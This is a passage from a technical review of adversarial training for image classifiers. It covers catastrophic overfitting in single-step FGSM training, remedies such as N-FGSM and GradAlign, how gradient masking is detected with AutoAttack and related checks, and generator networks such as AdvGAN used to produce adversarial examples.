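It is hard to predict whether a given run will collapse. On ImageNet at 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that a model trained using FGSM with a random start had 0.1% accuracy under PGD, while one trained with plain FGSM had 20.6%. *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) reports the reverse at the same budget, with 16.5% for the random start and 0.08% for plain FGSM. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat their ImageNet runs with other random seeds, so neither ordering is reliable.

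The most detailed record of a collapse comes from Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*. Pan saved a network's weights every 100 batches during plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10, along with a running average of the weights. Between two successive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on original pictures rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept an accuracy under PGD of 44–46% throughout. Pan then evaluated networks on the straight line between the two sets of weights:

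$$\theta(a) = \bar{\theta} + a\,(\theta - \bar{\theta}), \qquad 0 \le a \le 1$$

Here θ̄ is the running average and θ the current weights. After the collapse, moving from a = 0 to a = 1 removed 69–77% of the accuracy under PGD but changed the training loss by at most 7.5%. Pan concludes that the weights drifted in a direction that barely affects the training loss, rather than reaching a better minimum, so training did not correct the drift.

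Drift may not fully explain the collapse. Pan trained with strong label smoothing, which replaces the correct label with a mixture of all ten. Even a perfect classifier then has a loss of about 1.4, and one that guesses evenly has 2.3, so large changes in behaviour appear as small percentage changes in the loss. Resetting the weights to their average also failed to rescue plain FGSM training. With no limit on resets, the program reset the weights 68 times in 100 epochs, which Pan attributes to a persistent bias in the drift. Such a bias would be expected if the collapsed state lowers the training loss. The final masking is thus the kind that Tramèr and colleagues described, but its timing and suddenness depend on the course of training.

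*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that, before the collapse, the attack step lowers the loss on a few training examples instead of raising it. According to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), a collapsing network almost completely loses the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a planted trigger pattern. This comparison resembles Kurakin and colleagues' account of label leaking, with FGSM's own pattern as the trigger.

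These accounts are compatible with loss of local linearity, which is still the best-supported explanation. Gradient alignment falls when training collapses, and a penalty that keeps it high prevented collapse at every perturbation budget Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried.

### More noise

De Jorge and colleagues found a cheaper way to keep the loss close to linear. Their method, N-FGSM, adds noise to the picture and then takes a full FGSM step from the noisy version:

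$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \eta + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,\, x+\eta,\, y)\big), \qquad \eta \sim \text{Uniform}[-k, k]^d$$

"Make Some Noise" usually sets the noise range to k = 2ε and the step size to α = ε. It omits the projection, so a pixel can move by up to 3ε. The paper treats the noise as data augmentation, which doesn't need to stay within the attacker's budget. In the version with a projection, clipping removes part of the gradient step, and adding more noise makes the result more like random noise alone.

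N-FGSM did not collapse on CIFAR-10 at any budget up to 16/255. Its accuracy under PGD was 48.1% at 8/255 and 27.7% at 16/255, roughly the same as GradAlign's, and it used no more compute than ordinary FGSM training. The default settings are not always enough. A larger network needed noise of 4ε at 16/255, and the 18-layer network needed 3ε at 12/255 on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

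N-FGSM's success contradicts Andriushchenko and Flammarion's view that a random start helps only by shortening the change, since N-FGSM's changes are longer than FGSM's. When de Jorge and colleagues enlarged the step without adding noise, training still collapsed, so length alone does not help. Their plots show that the loss around pictures stays smooth after N-FGSM training, much as it does with GradAlign. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) also found that noise increased local linearity, while three other common augmentations, which erase or blend parts of pictures, did not. Shortening the step and adding heavier noise therefore seem to be two different ways to keep FGSM accurate.

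### Smaller steps and early stopping

Reducing the step size is the simplest remedy, but it limits the size of the perturbations the network trains on. With steps of 7/255, the network never trains on a change of 8/255. At larger perturbation budgets, this approach performs worse than PGD training.

Some methods adjust the step for each picture or pixel. According to *SORA* (2026), ZeroGrad leaves out the parts of the update where the gradient is negligible. In de Jorge and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, ZeroGrad avoided collapse, but its accuracy under PGD was 13.1% at 16/255. A method by Kim and co-authors evaluates the network at several points along the FGSM step. Its accuracy fell from 33.0% at 8/255 to 1.9% at 16/255.

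Early stopping doesn't change the training method, but uses the network as it was just before the collapse. Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training pictures after each epoch and stopped training when accuracy suddenly dropped. This raised the final accuracy of plain FGSM training under PGD from 0% to 38.9%, but accuracy on original pictures fell from 85.2% to 71.1% because training ended too soon. With perturbations of up to 16/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that FGSM training with a random start and early stopping reached 22.2% accuracy under attack, compared with 30.7% for ten-step PGD training.

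The check must also be strong enough to detect the collapse. In Pan's runs, accuracy under three PGD steps of 2/255 each rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was defeating the network. Three such steps can change a pixel by at most 6/255, so this attack could not use the full budget.

### Regularizers for single-step training

GradAlign is a regularizer, an extra term in the training loss. Several other regularizers need less computation and penalise the network when its outputs for a picture and for the altered version differ too much. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, retrained more than twenty fast methods with the same network designs, training schedule and data. They ran each method three times, for 100 epochs each time, with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

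NuAT, which penalises output differences across a whole batch, reached 50.1% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 but only 14.4% on CIFAR-100, where the best multi-step training reached 26.9%. LIET, which removes information about the label during training, reached 50.0% on CIFAR-10 and 26.6% on CIFAR-100. A regulariser against the abnormal examples that precede a collapse did not improve on N-FGSM on either dataset.

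ELLE penalises departures from linearity without GradAlign's double differentiation. Its networks averaged 47.2% accuracy under 50-step PGD on CIFAR-10 but 32.5% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25 points across the three runs. The gap between the two attacks was about 5 points for N-FGSM and less than 4 for multi-step training. In at least one ELLE run, PGD probably missed many adversarial examples that AutoAttack found, so masking can occur even with a regularizer meant to prevent it, and 50 gradient steps may not be enough to reveal it.

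De Jorge and colleagues found that two related regularization methods, NuAT and GAT, also collapsed at larger perturbation budgets with their default form of noise, but not when combined with N-FGSM. At a budget of 10/255, GAT combined with N-FGSM reached 45.0% accuracy under PGD, compared with 43.3% for GAT alone and 41.6% for N-FGSM alone.

Two newer methods come close to multi-step training at 8/255. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) attributes the collapse to gradients that concentrate in a few pixels. Its method changes the shape of the FGSM step according to how concentrated the gradients are, which adds 2% to the computation of FGSM training. With a noisy start and a penalty on inconsistent outputs, the method reached 49.6% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

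Pan's remedy scores highest, at 50.45% averaged over four runs. It uses two penalties on output differences and, after every epoch, measures accuracy under PGD on held-out images. If that accuracy has fallen more than 8 points below its best value, the method replaces the weights with their running average. Without these resets, two of four runs collapsed and the mean was 29.1%.

The evidence for the resets is thin, however. They occurred in only one of the four final runs, and that run recovered to 50.6%. When Pan repeated it with a threshold of 10 points, the reset came one epoch later and the network finished at 7.9%. Pan also calculates that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The lead over NuAT is a third of a point, and the experiments cover only a budget of 8/255.

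### Cost and robust accuracy

A forward pass computes the network's output, and a backward pass computes gradients from it. FGSM training needs one pair of passes to compute the attack and another to update the weights. The table combines de Jorge and colleagues' PGD results with Pan and Yao's AutoAttack results and training times, all for CIFAR-10. The last row comes from Pan.

| Training method | Forward and backward passes per update | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Training time |
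|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2 pairs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% | 33 min |
| FGSM, random start | 2 pairs | 46.1% | 0.0% | 43.1% | 32 min |
| N-FGSM | 2 pairs | 48.1% | 27.7% | 47.8% | 32 min |
| GradAlign | cost of about 6 pairs | 48.1% | 26.6% | 48.0% | 94 min |
| PGD, two steps | 3 pairs | 49.6% | 9.6% | – | – |
| PGD, ten steps | 11 pairs | 51.3% | 32.2% | 50.5% (multi-step, averaged weights) | 117 min |
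| Output penalties with weight resets | 3 forward, 2 backward | – | – | 50.5% | 63 min |

The PGD and AutoAttack columns come from different training schedules, so scores are comparable only within a column. Plain FGSM scores 37.3% under AutoAttack because Pan and Yao kept the best checkpoint from each run, a form of early stopping that hides the collapse.

Pan and Yao write that good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. In their CIFAR-10 benchmark, these methods surpass PGD training only when it is run without weight averaging and its score drops to 44.3%. A generator attacker therefore has to compete with N-FGSM on compute and with multi-step PGD on robust accuracy. It has the most room to improve on single-step methods at large perturbation budgets. At 16/255, N-FGSM is 4.5 points behind ten-step PGD, and even two-step PGD collapsed in some runs.

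## How can masking be told from robustness, and does multi-step training pass?

A network that keeps its accuracy under PGD may have few adversarial examples within the budget, or it may have many that PGD fails to find. Robust accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of masking. Each compares two attacks or two budgets, one of which should cause at least as many errors as the other. If that one causes fewer, the attack has missed adversarial examples.

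### The warning signs

One sign of masking is that a single-step attack such as FGSM causes more errors than a multi-step attack such as PGD. PGD can take a step like FGSM's and then correct it, so it should cause at least as many errors. If it causes fewer, its search has probably got stuck at a point where the loss is higher than at neighbouring points but well below the maximum. A badly chosen step size can have the same effect, so PGD's failure doesn't prove that the network is the cause.

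The check also misses the masking that single-step training produces. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, a network that had collapsed during FGSM training kept 73.0% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under PGD, which is the expected order. The study therefore adds a check for a large gap between FGSM and stronger attacks, because such a gap means the gradient at the original image is a poor guide for an attack. The gap was much smaller for a PGD-trained network, which kept 35.0% accuracy under FGSM and 29.5% under PGD.

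A transfer or gradient-free attack that succeeds more often than a white-box attack is stronger evidence of masking, because a white-box attacker could have submitted the same altered images. Thermometer encoding showed this pattern when its designers combined it with adversarial training. Accuracy was 80% under their white-box attack but 67% on examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network.

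The size of the gap between gradient-based and gradient-free attacks matters. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked an MNIST network with a proven accuracy of at least 93.3% at ε = 0.3. Its accuracy was 94.9% under the best gradient-based attack and 94.0% under a gradient-free attack, so a gap of about one percentage point can occur even when the gradient-based result is close to the network's true robustness. A stronger result from the gradient-based attack is only weak evidence of robustness, because gradient-free attacks work poorly on inputs with thousands of pixel values even when gradients aren't masked.

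An attacker who can change an image without limit can replace it with one from another class, so accuracy must fall to 0%. Any higher accuracy proves that the attack is failing. *Busting the Paper Ballot* reports that a ballot classifier kept 100% accuracy under a standard gradient attack that could set every pixel to any value. With a different loss function, the attack reduced accuracy to 0%.

Passing this test means much less. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* includes a network trained by feature scattering, a defence discussed below. The network passed, since unlimited PGD reduced its accuracy to 0%, but at a budget of 8/255 its accuracy was 67.5% under PGD and 39.0% under AutoAttack. With a large budget, PGD can move beyond the region where the gradients are misleading, and the test then doesn't show whether they are misleading within the smaller budget.

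Accuracy should also fall as the budget grows, and a rise proves that the attack has missed adversarial examples. Another of the ballot networks had 16.8% accuracy at a budget of 4 brightness levels, 30.4% at 8 and 64.7% at 16. If accuracy barely falls, that is suspicious but not proof. Doubling the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 cut accuracy under PGD from 67.5% to 61.5% for the feature-scattering network, and from 29.5% to 8.0% for the PGD-trained one.

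Random search should not find adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. Athalye and colleagues suggest drawing 100,000 or more random points within the budget. Because random search is such a poor attack, it seldom succeeds, but a success is strong evidence of masking. In the earlier illustration, where ten pixel values each had to fall within their own favourable 26% of the range, 100,000 draws would find an error only about 13% of the time.

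A jagged loss surface, a sign not on the original list, can suggest why an attack fails. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* plotted the loss along the gradient direction for several images. The loss rose quickly and stayed high in an undefended network, and rose much less in a robust one. In networks with masked gradients, it rose sharply close to the image and then fell back. Such plots are the weakest evidence of masking because they cover only one or two directions out of thousands, and nobody has set a threshold for how jagged a surface must be to indicate masking.

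### A defence that passed all five checks

Several papers then treated the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence did not rely on masking. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found that parametric noise injection, which adds a learned amount of random noise inside a network, had passed this checklist even though it relied on masking.

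Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained a 50-layer network on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without noise, at a budget of 4/255. Under ten-step PGD, the plain network had 50.9% accuracy and one with noise in its weights had 60.6%. When they repeated the attack on the noisy network, averaging the gradient over 25 draws of the noise at each step, its accuracy fell to 44.5%. This was below the plain network's accuracy, so the noise had made the network less robust. The same reversal occurred in all 16 noisy networks they tested, including six transformers.

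The noisy gradients probably still pointed roughly the right way, which would explain why the checklist did not detect the masking. Every attack was weaker than it should have been, but PGD would still have beaten FGSM, and larger perturbation budgets would still have done more damage. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an attack with averaged gradients to the checklist, but they warn that even this may miss some cases, so passing the checks does not rule out masking.

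### Why very confident outputs give zero gradients

In the ballot networks, masking came from the arithmetic of the loss. A classifier's last layer outputs one number per label, called a logit and written z. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the total. The cross-entropy loss and its gradient are then

$$L = -z_y + \log\sum_{j} e^{z_j}, \qquad \nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

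Here y is the correct label and pᵢ is the probability the network assigns to label i. If p_y is close to 1, every other probability is close to 0, so each term in the gradient is multiplied by a number close to 0.

A tiny gradient does not by itself stop PGD, because PGD uses only the sign of each entry. The attack fails when the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero, which has no sign, so the pixels don't change. *Busting the Paper Ballot* gives an example with logits of 49.2 for "mark" and −48.6 for "no mark". Their exponentials are about 2 × 10²¹ and 8 × 10⁻²². In 32-bit arithmetic, their sum equals the first, and the probability of "no mark" rounds to 0, so the gradient is zero. A similar-looking mark had logits of 18.5 and −18.1, which gave "no mark" a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶, large enough for a non-zero gradient.

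On one of the ballot networks, the gradient at the first PGD step was zero for all 500 marks and all 500 blanks tested. A random start does not reliably fix this, because the gradient may also be zero at the new point.

Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant changes how confident a network is but not which label it chooses. Two classifiers can therefore make identical decisions, and have identical adversarial examples, while only one gives usable gradients. Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence. The network's accuracy was 81.3% on unaltered pictures and fell only to 79.7% under an attack on the cross-entropy loss, because almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the logits by a constant before computing the gradient made PGD far more effective.

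To remove the dependence on scale, Croce and Hein replaced the cross-entropy loss with the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

$$L_{\text{DLR}} = \frac{z_{\text{rival}} - z_y}{z_{\text{first}} - z_{\text{third}}}$$

The numerator of the DLR loss is the highest wrong-label logit minus the correct label's logit. The denominator is the largest of all the logits minus the third-largest. For logits of 5, 3 and 1, with the first label correct, the loss is (3 − 5)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all three logits by 100 leaves the loss at −0.5 but lowers the second label's probability from about 12% to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to 0. The loss is between −1 and 0 when the classifier is right and is positive only when it is wrong.

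On the CIFAR-10 defence above, a version of this loss cut accuracy to 41.2%. The formula needs at least three labels, so the ballot study kept only the numerator. Dropping the denominator removes the protection against scaling, but the loss still worked on the ballot networks.

### AutoAttack

Another weakness of PGD is its fixed step size. The best size differs between networks, and a tester who picks a poor one will overestimate robustness. Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD adjusts the step during the attack. It starts at 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted range, and halves the step at set checkpoints if fewer than three quarters of the moves since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if neither the best loss nor the step size has changed since then. After each halving, it resumes from the point with the highest loss found so far. The search therefore covers the range broadly at first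 and refines the result as the steps shrink.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of ordinary PGD on 43 networks. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. It lost mostly on networks where ordinary PGD worked best with steps of 2ε. Steps that large amount to a guided random search, so Croce and Hein take the success of such steps as a sign that the defence has made the loss unsuitable for gradient methods.

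AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts a picture as robust only if all of them fail:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD on a targeted version of the DLR loss. It makes nine separate attempts, each aimed at one of the wrong labels with the highest logits.
- FAB, a gradient-based attack that looks for the smallest change that causes an error. It also aims at nine wrong labels in turn.
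- Square Attack, a gradient-free random search that may query the network 5,000 times per picture.

The combination matters because each attack fails badly on some networks. Across the main tests, Auto-PGD on cross-entropy was up to 89 points short of the most effective attack, Square Attack up to 70 and FAB up to 59. The targeted DLR attack was never more than 12 points short. Against one defence, which made the network's output jump abruptly as the input changed, FAB found no adversarial examples, the targeted DLR attack left 32.3% accuracy and Square Attack left 20.4%. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack more queries and ten restarts, accuracy fell to 8.0% on a sample of 500 pictures, below the 18.5% that AutoAttack had left.

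### Published defences under AutoAttack

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. For the 49 deterministic networks, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but one case, where the difference was 0.03 points. Thirteen of the 49 lost more than 10 points, and eight of those lost more than 30. An MNIST defence fell from 64.3% to 0%. Seven of the nine networks with random components also lost more than 10 points. Small differences deserve less weight, because some papers had used only part of the test set and Croce and Hein had to retrain some of the networks.

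The table gives results for six CIFAR-10 networks from the survey, all with a budget of 8/255.

| Training method | Unaltered pictures | Reported robust accuracy | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD training | 87.1% | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| FGSM, random start | 83.3% | 46.1% | 45.9% | 43.2% | 53.3% | 43.2% |
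| Feature scattering | 90.0% | 60.6% | 64.4% | 37.3% | 59.1% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.3% | 68.7% | 71.4% | 37.5% | 66.9% | 36.5% |
| Bilateral training, first network | 92.8% | 58.6% | 59.1% | 33.6% | 64.2% | 29.4% |
| Bilateral training, second network | 92.8% | 66.9% | 69.6% | 29.7% | 66.8% | 26.9% |

Feature scattering, adversarial interpolation and bilateral training all appeared to improve on PGD training by a wide margin but turned out to be less robust. AutoAttack lowered their measured robust accuracy by 24 to 40 points. Comparing gradient-free and white-box attacks would have shown a warning sign in three of the four networks, where Square Attack beat Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss. It would not have done so for the first bilateral network, where Auto-PGD was stronger than Square Attack, as a white-box attack should be, but still missed about half of the adversarial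 examples that AutoAttack found.

### The part played by label smoothing

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) trace the masking in feature scattering to label smoothing in *Guidance Through Surrogate*. With a smoothing factor δ, the target probability for the correct label is 1 − δ instead of 1. If p_y is the probability the network gives that label, the gradient of the training loss with respect to the label's logit changes from p_y − 1 to p_y − (1 − δ), so it reaches zero before the network is fully confident. They argue that this makes the loss smooth and flat near the training images, while large regions of adversarial examples remain further away.

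The argument is only a sketch, and it concerns the size of the gradients, which PGD ignores unless rounding produces a zero. Their experiment is more convincing. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with single FGSM steps from random starts up to six times the budget away, clipping the resulting examples to the budget. Without label smoothing, accuracy under 20-step PGD was 0%. When they raised only the smoothing parameter δ, this accuracy rose to about 75% at δ = 0.75, where the target for the correct label is only 25%. That is far above the 44.0% that standard PGD training reaches under AutoAttack. When they trained on ten-step examples instead, the effect was much smaller.

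Feature scattering combines single-step examples with strong label smoothing. Adversarial interpolation blends both images and labels. Bilateral training also alters the labels, and a similar mechanism may explain its results, although no experiment described here isolates that cause.

Both the loss and the choice of target mattered in breaking feature scattering. Auto-PGD left 64.4% accuracy with the cross-entropy loss, 49.0% with the untargeted DLR loss and 37.3% when it targeted one wrong label at a time. On the PGD-trained network, the three figures were within two points of each other. The cross-entropy gradient probably explains the difference, because it adds up the directions toward all the wrong labels, weighted by their probabilities. Smoothing makes those probabilities nearly equal, so the directions can partly cancel. A targeted attack avoids this by following only one direction.

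Label smoothing and very confident outputs are separate causes of masking. Smoothing keeps the probabilities away from 0 and 1, which prevents the rounding problem in the ballot networks, but it can still leave PGD with gradients that don't help it find adversarial examples.

### A recent defence that misled AutoAttack

AutoAttack has fixed settings, so a defence can make it give misleading results too. "Ensemble everything everywhere" (2024) feeds a network several noisy copies of a picture at different resolutions. It combines predictions from several of the network's layers using a rule called CrossMax, which rescales the predictions and picks a middling score for each label. The defence seemed promising partly because people could interpret its gradients. An attack that started from a blank image and aimed for "cat" produced an image with cat features. Earlier work had observed the same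 effect in robust networks.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found two signs of masking with existing tests. First, the loss surface was full of spikes, most of which disappeared when they switched off the defense's randomness. Second, when they retrained the network's last layer so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, the original attack found one only 60% of the time.

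Then they built an attack to suit the defence and tested it on 100 pictures from each dataset, with a budget of 8/255.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + computed with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + gradients averaged over the noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
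| + more steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax while generating the adversarial examples, then testing them on the unmodified defence. CrossMax had hidden the gradients without making the predictions much more robust. None of the techniques was new. Zhang and colleagues conclude that breaking such a defence now mostly takes patient use of known methods, and that neither AutoAttack nor intelligible gradients can substitute for an attack designed for the defence.

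Their own work shows that attacks need checking too. An earlier version of their evaluation ran several attacks in sequence and restarted the budget for each one, so the final changes could be ten times too large. One of the defence's designers found the error. A successful attack is proof of an adversarial example only if the altered picture is within the budget, so the corrected evaluation saves the pictures and checks them with a separate program.

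### RobustBench

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack as its standard test. It restricts which networks may enter, to exclude defences that only make gradient attacks fail. By 2022 it covered more than 120 networks and listed each one's accuracy under AutoAttack and its lowest accuracy under any known attack.

The two figures can differ, and the second can keep falling. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, wrote a program that builds a set of attacks by repeatedly adding the one that breaks the most additional pictures per step of computation. They built one set for each of two ways to measure the budget, using one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network for each, and applied the sets unchanged to 45 leading entries. For 29 of them, the sets gave a lower robust accuracy than any earlier attack. Even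 a top entry's score is therefore an upper limit on its robust accuracy.

As of May 2026, RobustBench still invites researchers to submit better attacks and evaluations designed for a particular defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a recent state-of-the-art defence under white-box attack, which means the attacker would still succeed on about three images in ten.

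### The verdict on multi-step training

Athalye and colleagues' 2018 case study covered nine defences whose papers claimed robustness to white-box attacks but offered no proof. PGD training was one of two that did not rely on obfuscated gradients. Of the seven that did, four were CIFAR-10 defences with a budget of 0.031, and the new attacks reduced their accuracy to between 0% and 9%. PGD training kept 47% accuracy on the same dataset at the same budget.

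The other exception was cascade adversarial training, which adds multi-step examples from an earlier network to single-step training. It did not mask its gradients either, but its accuracy was about 15% at half the budget, compared with more than 70% for PGD training.

Athalye and colleagues gave two reasons for thinking that PGD training does not obfuscate gradients. Gradient attacks on the trained network often succeed, which they could not do if the gradients were useless, and the network's designers had already run all the checks on the list. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* later reported results that support this view. A network trained with seven PGD steps at 8/255 had 29.5% accuracy under PGD, 39.0% under a gradient-free attack and 27.5% under AutoAttack. Its accuracy fell to 0% when the perturbation size was unlimited.

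Croce and Hein's results show the same pattern for the standard PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network. AutoAttack lowered its reported accuracy by only 3 points. The three gradient-based attacks use different losses and search methods, but the accuracies they produced were within half a point of each other. Square Attack left accuracy about 8 points higher than any of them did. The accuracy of an adversarially trained ImageNet network fell further, from 33.4% to 27.6% at 4/255, but the network showed none of the large disagreements between attacks that exposed feature scattering.

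There are small exceptions. On MNIST, at ε = 0.3, the PGD-trained network kept 88.6% accuracy under Square Attack and 90.6% under the best gradient-based attack. PGD had therefore missed some adversarial examples, as Mądry and colleagues had conceded it might. This 2-point gap is closer to the provably robust network's gap than to those of the broken defences.

Standard PGD training therefore passes, although its robust accuracy is uncertain by a few percentage points, and these tests can't rule out that stronger attacks would lower it further. The result holds only for the kind of change used in training. Athalye and colleagues note that training against changes limited per pixel gives little protection against changes limited by a different measure.

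But taking many steps is not enough by itself. In Croce and Hein's tests, the accuracy of one network that combined adversarial training with a different training loss fell from a reported 55.0% to 43.5%. An attack on the cross-entropy loss had left it at 57.1%, which overstated the network's robustness by more than 13 points.

Thermometer encoding is a clearer case. Its designers trained the network on examples from a seven-step attack adapted to the encoding, but the encoding made that attack weak. When Athalye and colleagues attacked the trained network with better gradients, accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, well below the level that PGD training reaches without the encoding. The training examples had been far from the worst case, so the inner maximization had failed despite its seven steps.

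## How does a generator produce adversarial examples during training?

PGD runs a new search for every picture and discards the result once the classifier has trained on it. A generator, the neural network that would replace this search, stores what it learns in its weights, so once trained it usually needs only a single pass to attack a new picture. Training the generator still uses the classifier's gradients, because they show how the generator's output should change.

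### Generators that attack a fixed classifier

Early generators attacked classifiers that had already finished training. Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained generators to alter a handwritten digit so that a given classifier would read it as some other digit t. If f(x) is the list of probabilities that the classifier outputs for x, and φ stands for the weights of the generator g, then training minimizes

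$$\sum_{i}\Big[\beta\,L_2\big(g_\phi(x_i),\,x_i\big)+L_2\big(f(g_\phi(x_i)),\;r(f(x_i),t)\big)\Big]$$

L₂ measures Euclidean distance. The first term keeps the altered picture close to the original, and β sets its weight. The second term pulls the classifier's output toward r, a copy of the original output changed so that t ranks first. To compute r, the program gives t a value 1.5 times the highest probability, then rescales all the values to add up to 1. For example, if the classifier gives 70% to "3", 20% to "8" and 10% to "7", and t is 7, then r is 54% for "7", 36% for "3" and 10% for "8". The picture needs less alteration because the other labels stay in their original order.

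This loss sets no fixed limit on how much the images can change, so β controls the size of the changes. One of the generators succeeded in 66.6% of attempts at β = 0.01 and in 91.4% at β = 0.001, but the altered digits looked less like the originals at the lower β.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, introduced AdvGAN, which builds on the generative adversarial network, or GAN. In a GAN, a generator produces imitations of real data while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from the real thing. AdvGAN's generator G outputs a change to a picture, and its discriminator D estimates the probability that a picture is unaltered. The total loss is

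$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_x\,\ell_f\big(x+G(x),t\big)+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\log D(x)+\log\big(1-D(x+G(x))\big)\big]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\max\big(0,\lVert G(x)\rVert_2-c\big)$$

The generator tries to lower this loss and the discriminator tries to raise it. The first term is small when the classifier f gives the altered picture the wrong label t. The second is small when the discriminator judges the altered picture to be unaltered, and the third penalizes changes whose Euclidean length exceeds c. On MNIST, with no pixel changing by more than 0.3, AdvGAN succeeded 98.3% of the time. Without the discriminator term, success fell to 91.1%, so training the generator to make realistic pictures also made the attack stronger.

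A trained generator produces adversarial examples quickly because it no longer needs the classifier. AdvGAN produced 1,000 in less than 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for FGSM. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *AI-GAN*, give 0.7 seconds for PGD. These times exclude training the generator. Xiao and colleagues suggested that this speed could accelerate adversarial training. Baluja and Fischer noted more generally that adversarial examples can supply training data where a model is weak.

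AdvGAN could also be a strong attack. It reduced accuracy to 88.9% on the PGD-trained MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues published as a challenge. In Croce and Hein's tests, the best gradient-based attack on a PGD-trained MNIST network reduced accuracy only to 90.6%. If both tests used the same network, the generator produced adversarial examples that a direct gradient search did not find.

But a generator is specific to the classifier it trained on. One of Baluja and Fischer's generators succeeded 82.5% of the time against the classifier it had trained on, and 15.7% against a classifier of the same design with different initial random weights. During adversarial training the classifier changes with every update, so a generator trained once at the start would soon be out of date.

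Retraining restores much of the generator's strength. In *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020) trained new generators against a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network. These generators reduced the network's accuracy to between 50.4% and 50.5%, almost as low as the 50.0% that 20-step PGD reached. A generator used in adversarial training therefore has to keep learning alongside the classifier.

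### Training both networks together

Wang and Yu (2019), in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks*, train the classifier and the generator on a single objective, which the classifier lowers and the generator raises:

$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\phi}\;F(\theta,\phi),\qquad F(\theta,\phi)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[L(\theta,x_i,y_i)+\lambda\,L\big(\theta,\;x_i+\varepsilon\,G_\phi(x_i),\;y_i\big)\Big]$$

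The first loss is on the original picture and the second is on the altered one. The factor λ balances the two losses, which Wang and Yu weight equally. The inner maximum is over φ, a single set of weights used for every picture, whereas in ordinary adversarial training it is over a separate change δᵢ for each picture.

The generator's last layer applies the tanh function, which turns any number into one between −1 and 1. Multiplying the result by ε keeps the change to each pixel within the budget. With a budget of 8 brightness levels, a value of 0.5 before the tanh becomes a change of 3.7 levels, and a value of 3 becomes a change of just under 8.

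The program trains the generator by gradient ascent. By the chain rule, the gradient for its weights is

$$\nabla_\phi F=\lambda\,\varepsilon\sum_{i}J_i^{\top}\,\nabla_x L\big(\theta,\;x_i+\varepsilon\,G_\phi(x_i),\;y_i\big)$$

where Jᵢ holds the derivatives of the generator's output for picture i with respect to φ. The factor ∇ₓL is the same kind of gradient that FGSM uses, but the program computes it at the altered picture instead of the original. FGSM would use each of these gradients to move one picture. Here they all go into one update of the generator, which then affects the changes to every other picture as well.

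When each network took one step at a time, the classifier tended to overpower the generator. Training could then settle where small changes to φ no longer raised the loss, even though a longer search would have found a stronger generator. Wang and Yu therefore take five generator steps on each mini-batch (the pictures used for one update) before updating the classifier. On MNIST, they use five rounds of five steps.

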